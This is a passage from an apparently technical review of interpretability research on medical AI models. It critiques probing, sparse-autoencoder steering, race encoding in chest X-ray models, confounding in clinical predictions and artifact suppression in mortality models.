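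If the refined search kept the original 65 detections, about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards were not missed. Basu and colleagues argue that this mislabeling affects steered and unsteered responses alike, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But steering can't correct an error that the model didn't make. Steering could also seem to correct an error just by changing the wording from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor".

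### What could the probe have detected?

The source of a case gave away much of the answer. A physician on the research team wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones. A classifier that recognized the source and nothing else would have an AUROC of about 0.83:

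(132/144)·(188/256) + ½·[(132/144)·(68/256) + (12/144)·(188/256)] ≈ 0.83

The probe did better than that, so it must have detected something else too. The paper reports no probe results within either source, but the overall AUROC limits how bad they could be. The AUROC is based on comparing each of the 144 hazardous cases with each of the 256 harmless ones, and the probe ranked about 680 of these 36,864 pairs wrongly. If all 680 were among the 8,976 pairs in which the physician wrote both cases, the AUROC for the physician's cases would still be about 0.92. If they were all among the 2,256 pairs of real messages, the AUROC for real messages would be only about 0.70. The probe therefore works well on the physician's cases but may work much less well on real messages.

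A high AUROC also doesn't require much medical reasoning by the model. The probe used activations averaged over all the tokens in a case. At layer 0, where the model has done little or nothing to combine the words, such a probe already reached 0.96. Most of the information was therefore available from the vocabulary of the case. It would help to know how well a classifier does with word counts alone.

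### Zero corrections in 79 missed hazards

Basu and colleagues trained their own SAE on the model's layer 14 to find latents to steer. Of its 16,384 latents, 3,695 were significantly associated with hazards. They set the top 20 latents to their average values on the hazards the model detected, and then to twice those values. Neither change corrected any of the 79 missed hazards or caused the model to miss any of the 65 it had detected. The 95% confidence interval for the correction rate extends to 4.6%, or to about 9% if only 39 of the hazards were really missed.

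The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. They didn't test this, and the details make it doubtful. They report that the steering produced "exactly zero change in any model output". If this means that the text never changed, the later layers would have had to cancel the perturbation almost perfectly in every response, but the self-repair that other researchers have measured is partial and uneven. If only the verdicts stayed the same, compensation is possible, but the effect may also have been too small for the keyword search to detect.

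Basu and colleagues also argue that information can bypass a single layer through the residual stream. This is true if an experimenter edits the output of one attention or MLP layer, but they edited the residual stream itself, which later layers read from. Information could not have bypassed the stream, though it could have survived in the latents they didn't clamp.

Steering randomly chosen latents didn't change any verdicts either. The method also passed the SAE's reconstruction to the rest of the model, so a noticeable reconstruction error should have changed some responses, whichever latents the researchers picked. One simple explanation is that the modified activations never reached the later layers, perhaps because of a programming error. The paper doesn't report a check that would rule this out, such as comparing the logits before and after steering, or replacing all of the layer's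 activations with those from a different case and confirming that the response changes.

If the steering took effect, it may have been weak. The researchers chose latents that distinguish hazardous cases from harmless ones, then set each to its average value across detected hazards. If the model represents missed and detected hazards similarly, as the researchers believe, those latents would already have been close to those averages. Doubling the values is a stronger test, but it still affected only 20 latents, while about 1,455 were active on a typical token.

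The SAE may also be poor. The researchers trained it on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four per latent, all from the same 400 cases. With so many latents active at once, each might represent only a fragment of a concept. Because case source and hazard were closely linked, some of the 3,695 associated latents may respond to the physician's writing style.

A better SAE might not have solved the problem. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs and found only a weak relationship between how interpretable an SAE's latents were and how well the SAE worked for steering (a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement).

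Finally, the experiment raised latents but never removed them, so it can't show whether the model needed them for the 65 hazards it detected.

### Larger pushes and a missing rerun

In the same study, Basu and colleagues had more success with directions that didn't come from an SAE. They subtracted the average activation on missed hazards from the average on detected hazards and added the resulting direction at the last token. They did this at layer 22, calling it activation patching, and at layer 23, calling it a truthfulness separator vector, but this report counts both as steering.

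| Direction | Strength | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Detected hazards lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected minus missed, layer 22 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Detected minus missed, layer 22 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Detected minus missed, layer 23 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Detected minus missed, layer 23 | 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Random | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random | 5 | 3 | 9 |

At strength 1, the chosen directions did no better than a random one. The changes in verdicts might not be due to steering, because the model drew each word at random according to its probabilities in the original run but always picked the most probable word in these runs. That difference alone could change a dozen verdicts, and the paper doesn't report an unsteered run that used the second method. A push of length 1 is also probably tiny, since activations had lengths of about 1,600 in the smaller Qwen model that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered.

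The results at higher strengths are stronger evidence that the direction can affect the response. At strength 10, steering corrected 19 missed hazards and lost only 4 detections, which suggests that later layers don't cancel every change made at one layer. The true-and-false experiment also supports this. In the same Qwen model, Ahmad and colleagues removed 55% of the effect of a statement's truth on the verdict by giving just two neurons the values they had for the opposite statement.

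However, the researchers ran no random control at strength 10, and they apparently tested the direction on the same cases they had used to build it. The reported results also cover only hazardous cases. If steering also made the model recommend urgent care for harmless messages, it would have made the model more cautious but no better at recognizing hazards.

The remaining experiment used Steerling-8B, a language model that passes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts. On the physician's cases, it detected 47 hazards and missed 85. Setting hazard-related concepts to zero corrected 20.0% of the misses and lost 53.2% of the detections. Doing the same to random concepts corrected 30.6% of the misses and lost 61.7% of the detections. Basu and colleagues conclude that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general.

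But setting a random concept to zero usually changes almost nothing in this model, because 99.92% of concept activations were already below 0.01. The responses probably varied because the model drew its words at random. Suppose it had a 36% chance of detecting any given hazard, its average rate on these cases, and the researchers ran it again without steering. The second run would "correct" about 36% of the misses and "lose" about 64% of the detections, close to what happened with the random concepts.

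A second unsteered run would show how many verdicts change by chance. Without one, the experiment can't distinguish a small effect of the hazard concepts from no effect. Comparing the model's probabilities for the same words with and without steering would avoid the problem, because those probabilities don't depend on which words the model samples.

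## What has been shown in models of medical images and health records?

A researcher can change "white" to "African-American" in a patient note and measure the effect on the model's answer. A chest X-ray contains no such word, so it is much harder to find out whether an X-ray model uses race. Researchers have disputed this for several years, and the dispute began with evidence that the images reveal race.

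### Race in the images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally consider almost impossible. On images from outside the training datasets, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

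No simple explanation accounted for the models' ability to predict race from X-rays. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The information about race was also spread across the image. Models usually predicted race almost as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole, and they still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

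Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to predict race, so the results show that X-rays contain information about race, but not that a network trained to detect disease picks up or uses this information. Other kinds of image may contain less of it. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks trained on heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex well but race poorly, and that the race predictions apparently relied on known confounders.

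### From encoding to use

A model encodes an attribute if a probe can predict the attribute from its activations. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argued that encoding leaves open whether a model uses the attribute to detect disease. They examined disease models on two public X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, with four methods:

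- transfer learning, which reuses a trained network's layers for a new task, here predicting race
- multitask learning, which trains one network on several tasks together
- model inspection, which checks whether patient groups separate in the activations
- test-set resampling, which compares groups after balancing factors such as age and disease rates

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that this line of work found that disease models encoded race about as well as a network trained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet. Training on X-rays therefore seems to have added little or no racial shortcut. But a disease model's final layer could still use racial information that even a network trained on photographs preserves.

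Later papers describe the resampling results differently. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* says that differences in underdiagnosis tend to disappear after controlling for confounders. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) says more cautiously that resampling reduced some of the differences in error rates.

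Yang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, extended the probing to images of the eye and skin. They froze each disease model's layers, trained a new output to predict age, sex or race, and related its accuracy to fairness gaps, which are differences in performance between patient groups. Their heading for the result, "Algorithmic encoding of attributes leads to fairness gaps", is a causal claim, but a relationship between encoding and gaps across models could have another cause. For example, if a disease becomes more common with age, a model trained to detect it may encode age strongly and also perform differently in old and young patients, even if the encoding doesn't cause the difference.

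Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, came closer to an experiment by using multitask learning to study whether a model's fairness changes with how strongly it encodes an attribute. This is more informative than comparing unrelated models, but retraining a network can change much more than its encoding of that attribute.

### Removing race from the activations

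Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, edited the activations directly. They took 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and six image encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector x, none of which had trained on those X-rays. For each of 24 patient attributes, they estimated the part of x that a linear formula could predict from the attribute a, and subtracted it:

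x̃ = x − x̂(a)

They then trained a new classifier on x̃ and measured how much worse it detected ten findings, such as an enlarged heart.

| Attribute | AUROC for predicting the attribute | Average AUROC lost on findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex and race better than heart failure, but removing information about heart failure reduced performance at least ten times as much as removing information about sex or race. The strength of an attribute's association with the finding among the patients best predicted the reduction, explaining about half the variation. This makes sense because heart failure often enlarges the heart and causes fluid in the lungs, so removing information about it also removes some of the visible signs that the classifier uses.

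Kim and colleagues describe their measure as associational. Because they trained a new classifier after each removal, the result shows that a classifier can do nearly as well without the linear race signal. The original classifier might still have used that signal, and the new one might have switched to a correlated part of x. The removal was also incomplete, since a small neural network could still predict race from x̃ with an AUROC of 0.91. A nonlinear removal method gave the same ranking for the five attributes tested, with race and sex at the bottom.

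A model's use of race can also change its error rates while barely affecting the AUROC. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for images without a finding and 2 for images with it. The model reports the finding when the score exceeds 1.28, which gives a false positive rate of 10%. Now suppose the model's use of race adds 0.5 to every Black patient's score, and Black patients make up a fifth of the sample. Their false positive rate rises to 22%, but the AUROC among them stays the same, and the AUROC for the whole sample falls only from 0.921 to 0.917. Removing this effect would eliminate a 12-point gap in false positive rates and slightly raise the AUROC, so Kim and colleagues' measure would not detect the model's dependence on race.

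Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 X-ray classifiers, built on nine image encoders, in two hospitals that recorded race. No classifier had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC in either hospital. But the false positive rate differed significantly between racial groups for 107 classifiers in one hospital (median difference 12 percentage points) and for 54 in the other (median 6).

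These gaps don't establish that the classifiers use race, since the groups may differ in illness or in how staff took the images. The pattern also held for encoders trained on racially balanced data and for an encoder with random weights. A random encoder hasn't learned anything about race, but the trained classifier on top of it could use any racial signal the random weights preserve.

A more direct test is possible because these classifiers are logistic regressions. If w is the list of weights in the original classifier, the part of x that is linearly predictable from race adds exactly w · x̂(a) to the score. A researcher could subtract this amount without training a new classifier and see how much of the gap in false positives disappears. But x̂(a) would still include anything in the image that correlates with race, such as signs of a disease that is more common in one group.

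Kim and colleagues report racial differences in AUROC averaging 0.069 across nine models, which appears to conflict with Lotfinia and colleagues' results. Some of this may be noise, because the measured gap between the best and worst of several groups is above zero even when the model works equally well for all of them. The labels also differed, because Kim and colleagues left out images whose reports didn't mention a finding, while Lotfinia and colleagues counted those as negative.

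### Steering a radiology report

Researchers have also begun to train SAEs on X-ray models. Some of this work examines only co-activation. For example, *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) used correlations and automatically generated names to evaluate latents from the X-ray model MedCLIP.

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) also tested steering, in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. They studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that generates the findings section of a report from a chest X-ray, earlier images and text about the patient. Their SAE had 16,384 latents at a middle layer. GPT-4o labelled the latents from text alone, and only 288 labels predicted latent activity well on new text (F1 above 0.75).

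They chose 67 latents that seemed likely to steer well, because they wanted to find out whether steering could work at all. They added each latent's direction at every token, at a strength of +10 or −10, while the model wrote reports for 7,906 studies. GPT-4o then judged whether each report had changed in the intended way, in other ways, or both.

| Latent's label | F1 of the label | Active tokens per 500,000 | Result at +10 |
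|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs, no abnormality | 0.87 | 1,761 | Only the intended change in 11.3% of reports, the best result |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.84 | 5,922 | Intended and unintended changes together in 27.4% |
| Rib fractures | 0.89 | 1,123 | Unintended changes in over half, almost no intended ones |
| Scoliosis | 0.90 | 486 | Same as rib fractures |
| Doctor notified by telephone | 0.86 | 999 | Same as rib fractures |

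The latents with the best labels did not steer best. Latents for collapsed lung tissue and for changes since an earlier image also produced the intended text in some reports. A latent for the position of a heart catheter failed in the paper's example. Steering had no noticeable effect in about 35% of cases.

Even a successful edit could be dangerous. In one example, steering with the clear-lungs latent changed a report of a new opacity "concerning for pneumonia" into a report of clear lungs. The judge gave this edit a perfect score because only the intended concept had changed.

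Latents that steered well at +10 also tended to steer well at −10 (rank correlation 0.90). Bouzid and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents behave roughly linearly. But any disturbance might change the report's content on common topics, and the judge would then count more intended changes for latents on those topics at both +10 and −10. The modest correlation between how often a latent was active and how well it steered (0.40) is consistent with either explanation. Steering with random directions and scoring the results against the same labels would help distinguish between the two explanations.

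The experiment also can't show whether evidence in the image reaches the report through these latents. The SAE's training data included only the last of the 1,369 tokens that represent each image, so most of what it learned came from text. To learn whether the model uses the pleural effusion latent when an image shows an effusion, a researcher would have to ablate the latent on such images.

### Choosing latents by their effect on errors

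Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, chose latents by what happened when they removed them. They wanted to reduce errors in the reports of three X-ray models, RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. To count errors, they used GREEN, a language model that compares a generated report with the radiologist's. If M is the number of findings that match and E is the number of significant errors, the score is

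GREEN = M / (M + E)

The screening had two steps. At each of four layers, they first kept the roughly 500 latents whose average activation differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They then ablated each of these latents alone on 100 validation cases and calculated

Δ = average errors with the latent ablated − average errors without ablation

They did this separately for false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severities. In the final system, they set latents with a negative Δ to zero because these seem to contribute to errors, and doubled those with a positive Δ because they seem to prevent errors.

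Screening by co-activation would have stopped after comparing activations with error counts, which can select the wrong latents. Very sick patients have more findings to report, so their reports contain more errors. A latent for pleural effusion might therefore be more active in reports with many errors even if it helps the model describe effusions correctly. Ablating it would then increase missed findings, so the full screen would mark it for doubling instead of removal. But the full screen can test only latents that pass the initial comparison, so it misses any latent that affects errors but is equally active in good and bad reports.

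The final system added only the difference made by the edits to the original activation, which kept the SAE's reconstruction error out of the model. An earlier version that mixed in the reconstruction itself made the reports much worse at moderate strengths. On 3,314 test cases, the results were as follows, with the composite combining GREEN and three other automatic scores:

| Model | GREEN, before and after | Composite, before and after |
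|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 27.7 → 28.8 | 31.5 → 33.2 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 28.5 → 31.4 | 33.3 → 35.7 |
| CheXOne | 22.3 → 24.9 | 25.0 → 29.2 |

The GREEN gains were statistically significant in all three models, but RadVLM's reports contained 635 more significant errors after steering. Missed findings fell by 654, while false findings rose by 1,112, about one extra for every three reports.

The score can improve while errors increase because recovering a missed finding both adds a match and removes an error. A report with one match and four missed findings scores 1/5, or 0.20. If steering recovers one of the missed findings but adds two false ones, the report has two matches and five errors, and the score rises to 2/7, or 0.29.

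Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report this trade-off. They argue that the steered reports are more complete, with some repeated stock phrases, and that missing a collapsed lung is worse than adding a harmless remark. They may be right, but radiologists would need to read the reports to check, because the automatic scores don't distinguish false findings that would lead to unnecessary treatment from those that wouldn't. On a second dataset, the same edits reduced total errors by 713, so the increase isn't inevitable.

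The effects of single latents are less certain than the overall gains. At layer 24, 494 of the 500 candidates increased false findings when ablated individually. It is unlikely that nearly every candidate specifically prevents false findings. Almost any disturbance at that layer may add them, or the unablated reports, which serve as the comparison for every latent, may have happened to contain unusually few. Ablating randomly chosen active latents would test the first possibility.

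The result for latent 15810 at layer 16 is particularly hard to explain. Ablating it added 0.30 false findings per report, or 30 in the 100 validation cases, the largest such effect at that layer. Yet the paper also reports that the latent is active in only 43 of 9,951 reports, typically when the model is repeating itself. At that rate, it would be active in fewer than one of the 100 cases, so ablating it should have changed almost nothing. Unless one or two reports contained most of the 30 added false findings, something other than the latent must have produced most of the difference.

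According to the paper, some latents also have opposite effects on different types of error. For instance, ablating latent 1925 increases missed findings by 0.37 per report and reduces wrong locations by 0.08. But a report can't give the wrong location for a finding it doesn't mention, so the drop in wrong locations may simply result from the increase in missed findings.

The "universal boosts" of the title are latents whose ablation increases errors. Their effects on the four error types looked similar across the three models, while the effects of latents that the system suppresses varied more. This similarity doesn't show that the models share clinical concepts, because two unrelated latents can both increase false findings. The researchers deliberately identify latents by their effects instead of their meanings, so their results provide little evidence about any particular clinical association.

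### Latents in health-record models

Some models read a patient's record as a sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory tests, and predict what comes next. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, applied SAEs to one such model trained on MIMIC-IV.

The paper reports that the latents organize medicine differently from the ICD diagnosis codes. Some individual latents are "candidate matches" to known syndromes, which are groups of signs and symptoms that tend to occur together. The latents' activations also agreed with ICD-based patient categories held out for testing, which is evidence of co-activation.

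The researchers did perturb the model, using patching to trace how simpler latents in one layer combine into syndrome latents in another. They report "measurable downstream effects in source-target pairs". These effects support the claim that one part of the model influences another. To show that the model uses a syndrome latent to predict a patient's death, for example, they would also have to show that patching the latent changes that prediction.

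In health records, a latent can correlate with an outcome because later events reveal that outcome. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained SAEs on FlatASCEND, a small health-record model. When probes could use a patient's full sequence of events, SAE latents predicted death better than the model's original activations. This advantage disappeared when the researchers restricted the sequence to a period that couldn't reveal the outcome. With that restriction, the AUROC on MIMIC-IV was 0.836 for the latents and 0.914 for the original activations. A latent that seems to represent a high risk of death might therefore partly represent events recorded because the patient was dying.

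### What can a researcher change at the input?

Measuring a mediated share requires two inputs that differ only in the property of interest. How closely a researcher can approach this depends on the type of data:

| Input | Possible edit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | Replace "white" with "African-American" | Other details may still suggest the patient's race |
| Health record | Delete the diagnosis code for heart failure | Prescriptions and tests for heart failure remain |
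| X-ray with a local object | Add or remove a pacemaker | The edit may leave visible traces |
| X-ray with a diffuse property, such as race | Generate a new version of the image | The new version may differ in other ways |

Deleting a diagnosis code from a health record is easy, but it can create a record that no hospital would produce. If the patient still takes several heart failure drugs, the model may infer the diagnosis from them. Deleting the drugs as well tests the combined effect of the code and the drugs. Codes are also an imperfect record of disease. Kim and colleagues counted patients as having a condition if its code appeared at any hospital admission, which could be after the X-ray.

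Local objects in images allow fairly clean experiments. In their skin-cancer study, Rane and colleagues inserted the artifacts themselves, so they knew exactly which images contained them. Gichoya and colleagues found the signal for race in nearly every part of the image, so researchers cannot edit race in the same way. Patching between X-rays of a Black patient and a white patient would also transfer differences in anatomy, illness and positioning.

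Image-editing models could eventually provide better pairs. *RoentMod* (2025) introduces one that modifies chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts. To use such a model for race, researchers would have to check that it changes the racial signal without changing signs of disease, which is difficult when nobody knows what the signal consists of. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that training a model on randomly altered copies of its images, known as image augmentation, made race harder to detect and improved fairness. But augmentation affects everything the model learns, so the improvement doesn't show that race had caused the unfairness.

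Models such as MAIRA-2 partly avoid the problem because they take text as input along with the image. A researcher could remove "pleural effusion" from the patient's earlier report, leave the X-ray unchanged, and see whether the pleural effusion latent becomes less active. She could then restore the words while holding the latent at its lower value. If the model stops reporting an effusion, the latent carries information from the earlier report, though it may also carry information from the image.

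## What does a causal result in the model say about patients and remedies?

A perturbation changes only a number inside the model, so it can establish what causes the model's output but not what causes a disease or a death. This distinction is easy to forget when the feature has a medical name.

### A drug that predicts death and prevents it

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients, half are severely ill. Doctors give a drug mostly to the severely ill, and it cuts the risk of death by a fifth for everyone who takes it.

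| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 800 patients, 192 deaths (24%) | 200 patients, 60 deaths (30%) |
| Mildly ill | 200 patients, 8 deaths (4%) | 800 patients, 40 deaths (5%) |
| All | 1,000 patients, 200 deaths (20%) | 1,000 patients, 100 deaths (10%) |

The drug saves lives in both groups, yet the patients who receive it die twice as often as those who don't, because most of them were severely ill before treatment. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

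Now suppose a model learns to predict death from notes that list the drug but don't record severity. If feature m is 1 when a note lists the drug and 0 otherwise, the best prediction is

logit = −2.20 + 0.81·m

Ablating m, the drug feature, on a treated patient's note lowers the predicted risk from 20% to 10%. The model does use this feature, which carries the whole effect of mentioning the drug (a mediated share of 100%). But withholding the drug from the 1,000 patients who got it would have raised the number of deaths among them from 200 to 250.

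The prediction is accurate, and a hospital could reasonably use it to decide whom to monitor closely. It would do harm only if someone used it to decide whom to treat. If the notes did record severity, a well-trained model would learn that the drug lowers the logit by 0.2 to 0.3. The same feature can therefore raise or lower a prediction depending on what else the notes contain, even though the drug's effect on patients stays the same.

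Mu and Chen (2026) report a similar case in a real model in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*. They trained models to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital, and in one of them, a latent for palliative care was among those that most increased the predicted risk. Readers know that patients receive palliative care because they are already seriously ill, so they are unlikely to conclude that the care causes death. They may not have that kind of knowledge about an unfamiliar drug or laboratory pattern.

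### Where a learned association can come from

An association that a model uses can have several origins, and ablation gives the same result for all of them.

| Origin | Possible example | Outside evidence that would help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| A real difference in prevalence | Gestational hypertension is more common among Black patients | A population study that measures everyone's blood pressure in the same way |
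| Unequal care | Doctors give one group less pain medication for the same injury | A comparison of treatment among patients with equal need |
| A documentation habit | Doctors ask one group about cocaine more often | A survey or drug test given to everyone |
| A stereotype | Text about one group mentions violence more often than events justify | Records of what patients actually did, collected without regard to group |

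A documentation habit alone can produce a large association. Suppose 10% of Black patients and 10% of white patients use cocaine, and everyone who is asked answers truthfully. If doctors ask 80% of Black patients and 40% of white patients, the notes will record cocaine use in 8% of Black patients and 4% of white patients. A model could learn this twofold difference and use it consistently, and more notes from the same doctors wouldn't reveal that the two groups use cocaine at the same rate.

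These origins can also occur together. A difference may be real but exaggerated. For example, nearly all the sarcoidosis patients in OLMo's vignettes were women, and Ahsan and colleagues could tell that this was an exaggeration only by comparing the vignettes with studies of patients.

### Using features to look for disease markers

Some researchers want to learn about patients and have little interest in what the model uses. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose using SAE features to discover early markers of disease. They trained an SAE on the output of each of three encoders, for abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory histories, which gave 4,285 features. They tested each feature against 141 diagnoses recorded one to four years after the scan.

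Of the 604,185 pairs, 4,463 passed a strict correction for multiple testing. These pairs involved 397 features, which the paper calls high-risk concepts. The analysis includes no ablation or steering. It doesn't need them because it uses SAEs to find predictors of health outcomes, a use that Peng and colleagues suggest.

Holland and colleagues go well beyond a list of correlations:

- They repeated the tests on new patients. The associations held up in 69% of cases at the original hospital and 74% at a second one. At the Mayo Clinic, where they tested only the image and report features, 55% held up.
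- They compared the features with 411 markers from published studies. Adding ten features per disease to the published markers raised the average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.774 across 21 diseases, though it didn't help for dementia.
- They adjusted each association for age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol, smoking and up to ten other features. Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (27%) remained.

The adjustment is most relevant to the problem in the drug example. Fluid in the abdomen (ascites) predicted ten liver diseases, but cirrhosis can cause both the fluid and later liver cancer. After an adjustment that included cirrhosis, only one of the ten associations remained.

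However, an adjustment can only account for the variables researchers include. Holland and colleagues left out any feature whose correlation with the one under study was 0.35 or higher, to avoid adjusting for a near-copy of it. When they studied enlarged spleen, this rule excluded liver disease, an obvious confounder. Enlarged spleen then appeared to predict liver cancer independently, but the association weakened in a separate analysis that adjusted for cirrhosis. The researchers acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the threshold and that surviving adjustment does not make an association causal.

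A treatment can also hide a real cause of disease, just as it can make a helpful drug look harmful. High cholesterol is an established cause of heart disease, yet the cholesterol features were not major predictors of it in this study. Holland and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the patients were taking statins.

Users of such a system can easily overlook these distinctions. In one demonstration, a user asks for the top ten "causes" of heart attacks, and the software returns a table of predictors. The odds ratio for one of them, a pattern of anemia and low albumin, falls from 1.46 to 1.00 after adjustment, which means no association remains.

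### Comparing a model with real cells

Researchers can switch off genes in laboratory-grown cells and compare the effects with causal effects inside a model of such cells, but they can't do the same with a patient's blood pressure. *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) makes this comparison for Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the gene activity of millions of single cells.

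He ablated one SAE feature at a time and recorded which features in later layers changed. The main Geneformer experiment used 120 features and 200 cells. Across both models and several conditions, he found 96,892 links where the change was large and consistent. When he repeated part of the experiment with fewer cells, the effect sizes on shared links correlated at 0.97 or higher, and all of them kept the same sign.

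He then compared the links with experiments that had used CRISPR interference to turn down one gene at a time. He represented each feature by the 15 genes that activate it most, so a link between two features becomes a set of predictions about pairs of genes. If ablating the first feature weakens the second, then turning down a gene from the first should reduce the activity of a gene from the second.

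In a leukemia cell line, the predicted direction was right for 52.08% of about 785,000 pairs. This is not even slightly better than guessing in any useful sense. About 85% of the predictions were decreases, and more than half of the measured changes were decreases too, so the two would often agree by coincidence. If 55% of the measured changes were decreases, for example, the expected agreement would be

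0.85 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 53.5%

The actual baseline for these cells was 52.06%. In a second cell line, agreement was 56.40% against a baseline of 56.05%. The size of a link in the model barely correlated with the size of the change in the cells. Agreement rose to about one percentage point above the baseline for genes whose control regions the first gene's protein is known to bind.

Kendiukhov's *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found the same contrast with a different test. Ablating 50 Geneformer features typically disturbed the model's output about 2.4 times as much for genes matching the feature's label as for other genes. But when he compared the features with CRISPR experiments on 48 regulatory genes, only three of those genes showed a response specific to their known targets.

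The models may still represent some gene regulation despite the mismatch. Converting one link into as many as 225 gene pairs could hide a real signal, and the main experiment favored features with good labels, which mostly concern basic processes such as cell division. Still, a causal effect can be almost perfectly reproducible inside a model and have almost no relation to what happens in a cell. Clinical researchers usually have no comparable experiment to check for such a mismatch.

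### Suppressing documentation artifacts

A model that predicts death from discharge notes might rely on line breaks, section templates or the placeholders that replace patients' names. Mu and Chen developed CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning) to prevent this. It works as follows:

1. Train an SAE on one layer of a clinical language model.
2. Show another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the ten excerpts on which each latent is most active, and ask what the latent represents. Do this three times.
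3. Select the latents that all three runs label as formatting or de-identification artifacts unrelated to mortality.
4. Subtract those latents' contributions from the original activations while training the later layers to predict death.

The three-run rule is cautious, accepting as artifacts only about half of the latents that at least one run labeled that way. But agreement between runs shows only that the labels are consistent, since a model that sees the same ten excerpts three times can repeat the same mistake. One suppressed latent supposedly detects phrases that refer the reader elsewhere, yet its example excerpt describes something as "unchanged from admission", which could matter medically. No clinician checked the labels. CAST also selects latents by co-activation alone and removes them whether or not they affect any prediction.

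Mu and Chen tested CAST on discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, where about 3.6% of patients in the test set died within 30 days. They compared it with ordinary training and with simply deleting the artifacts from the text. The table gives the AUROC, with one result for each of two types of SAE:

| Model and layer | Ordinary training | Artifacts deleted from the text | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 / 0.838 |
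| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 / 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 / 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 / 0.853 |

CAST significantly improved AUROC in four of the eight comparisons. It produced no significant improvement in precision-recall, which is more informative when deaths are rare. The F1 score improved in five comparisons when a predicted risk of 50% counted as a prediction of death, but in none when Mu and Chen chose each model's cutoff on separate data. The F1 gains therefore came largely from using a fixed 50% cutoff.

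The predicted probabilities became more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons, but they remained poor. The best model had an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.051. Predicting a 3.6% risk for every patient would give a lower, and therefore better, score of about 0.035 (0.036 × 0.964). The models probably overestimate risk because training gave each death about 27 times the weight of a survival.

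No one has yet tested whether CAST helps a model cope with a new hospital. The ideal robustness test would use notes from a hospital with different templates. Mu and Chen instead used MIMIC-III, which comes from the same hospital, and they say it should not count as a test of such a shift. Their SAEs had also trained on 120,000 MIMIC-III notes. On MIMIC-III, CAST raised ClinicalBERT's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.024, but at layer 8 of Clinical-Longformer every version of CAST did worse than ordinary training.

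CAST also estimates how much each remaining latent contributes to a prediction. In 30 test notes, these estimates ranked the latents in almost the same order as ablation did (rank correlation 0.98). The largest average increase in predicted mortality listed for ClinicalBERT's layer 11 came from a latent for a "soft" abdomen, which is a normal finding. This latent is missing from the main table of influential concepts. The table includes "COPD exacerbation", but the example excerpt for that latent mentions fever, worsening pain and drainage, and reads like standard advice on when to call a doctor. The model may still be relying on documentation habits that the labels don't show.

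### What a remedy reveals about the diagnosis

CAST might improve a model by reducing its reliance on artifacts, but removing some latents during training might also help for other reasons, such as making the training notes harder to memorize. Mu and Chen found that suppressing an equal number of mortality-related latents made predictions worse. This shows that the choice of latents matters, though removing medical information would be expected to hurt predictions. Suppressing randomly chosen latents that are equally active would be a better comparison. Repeating the training with other random seeds would also help, because Mu and Chen used only one.

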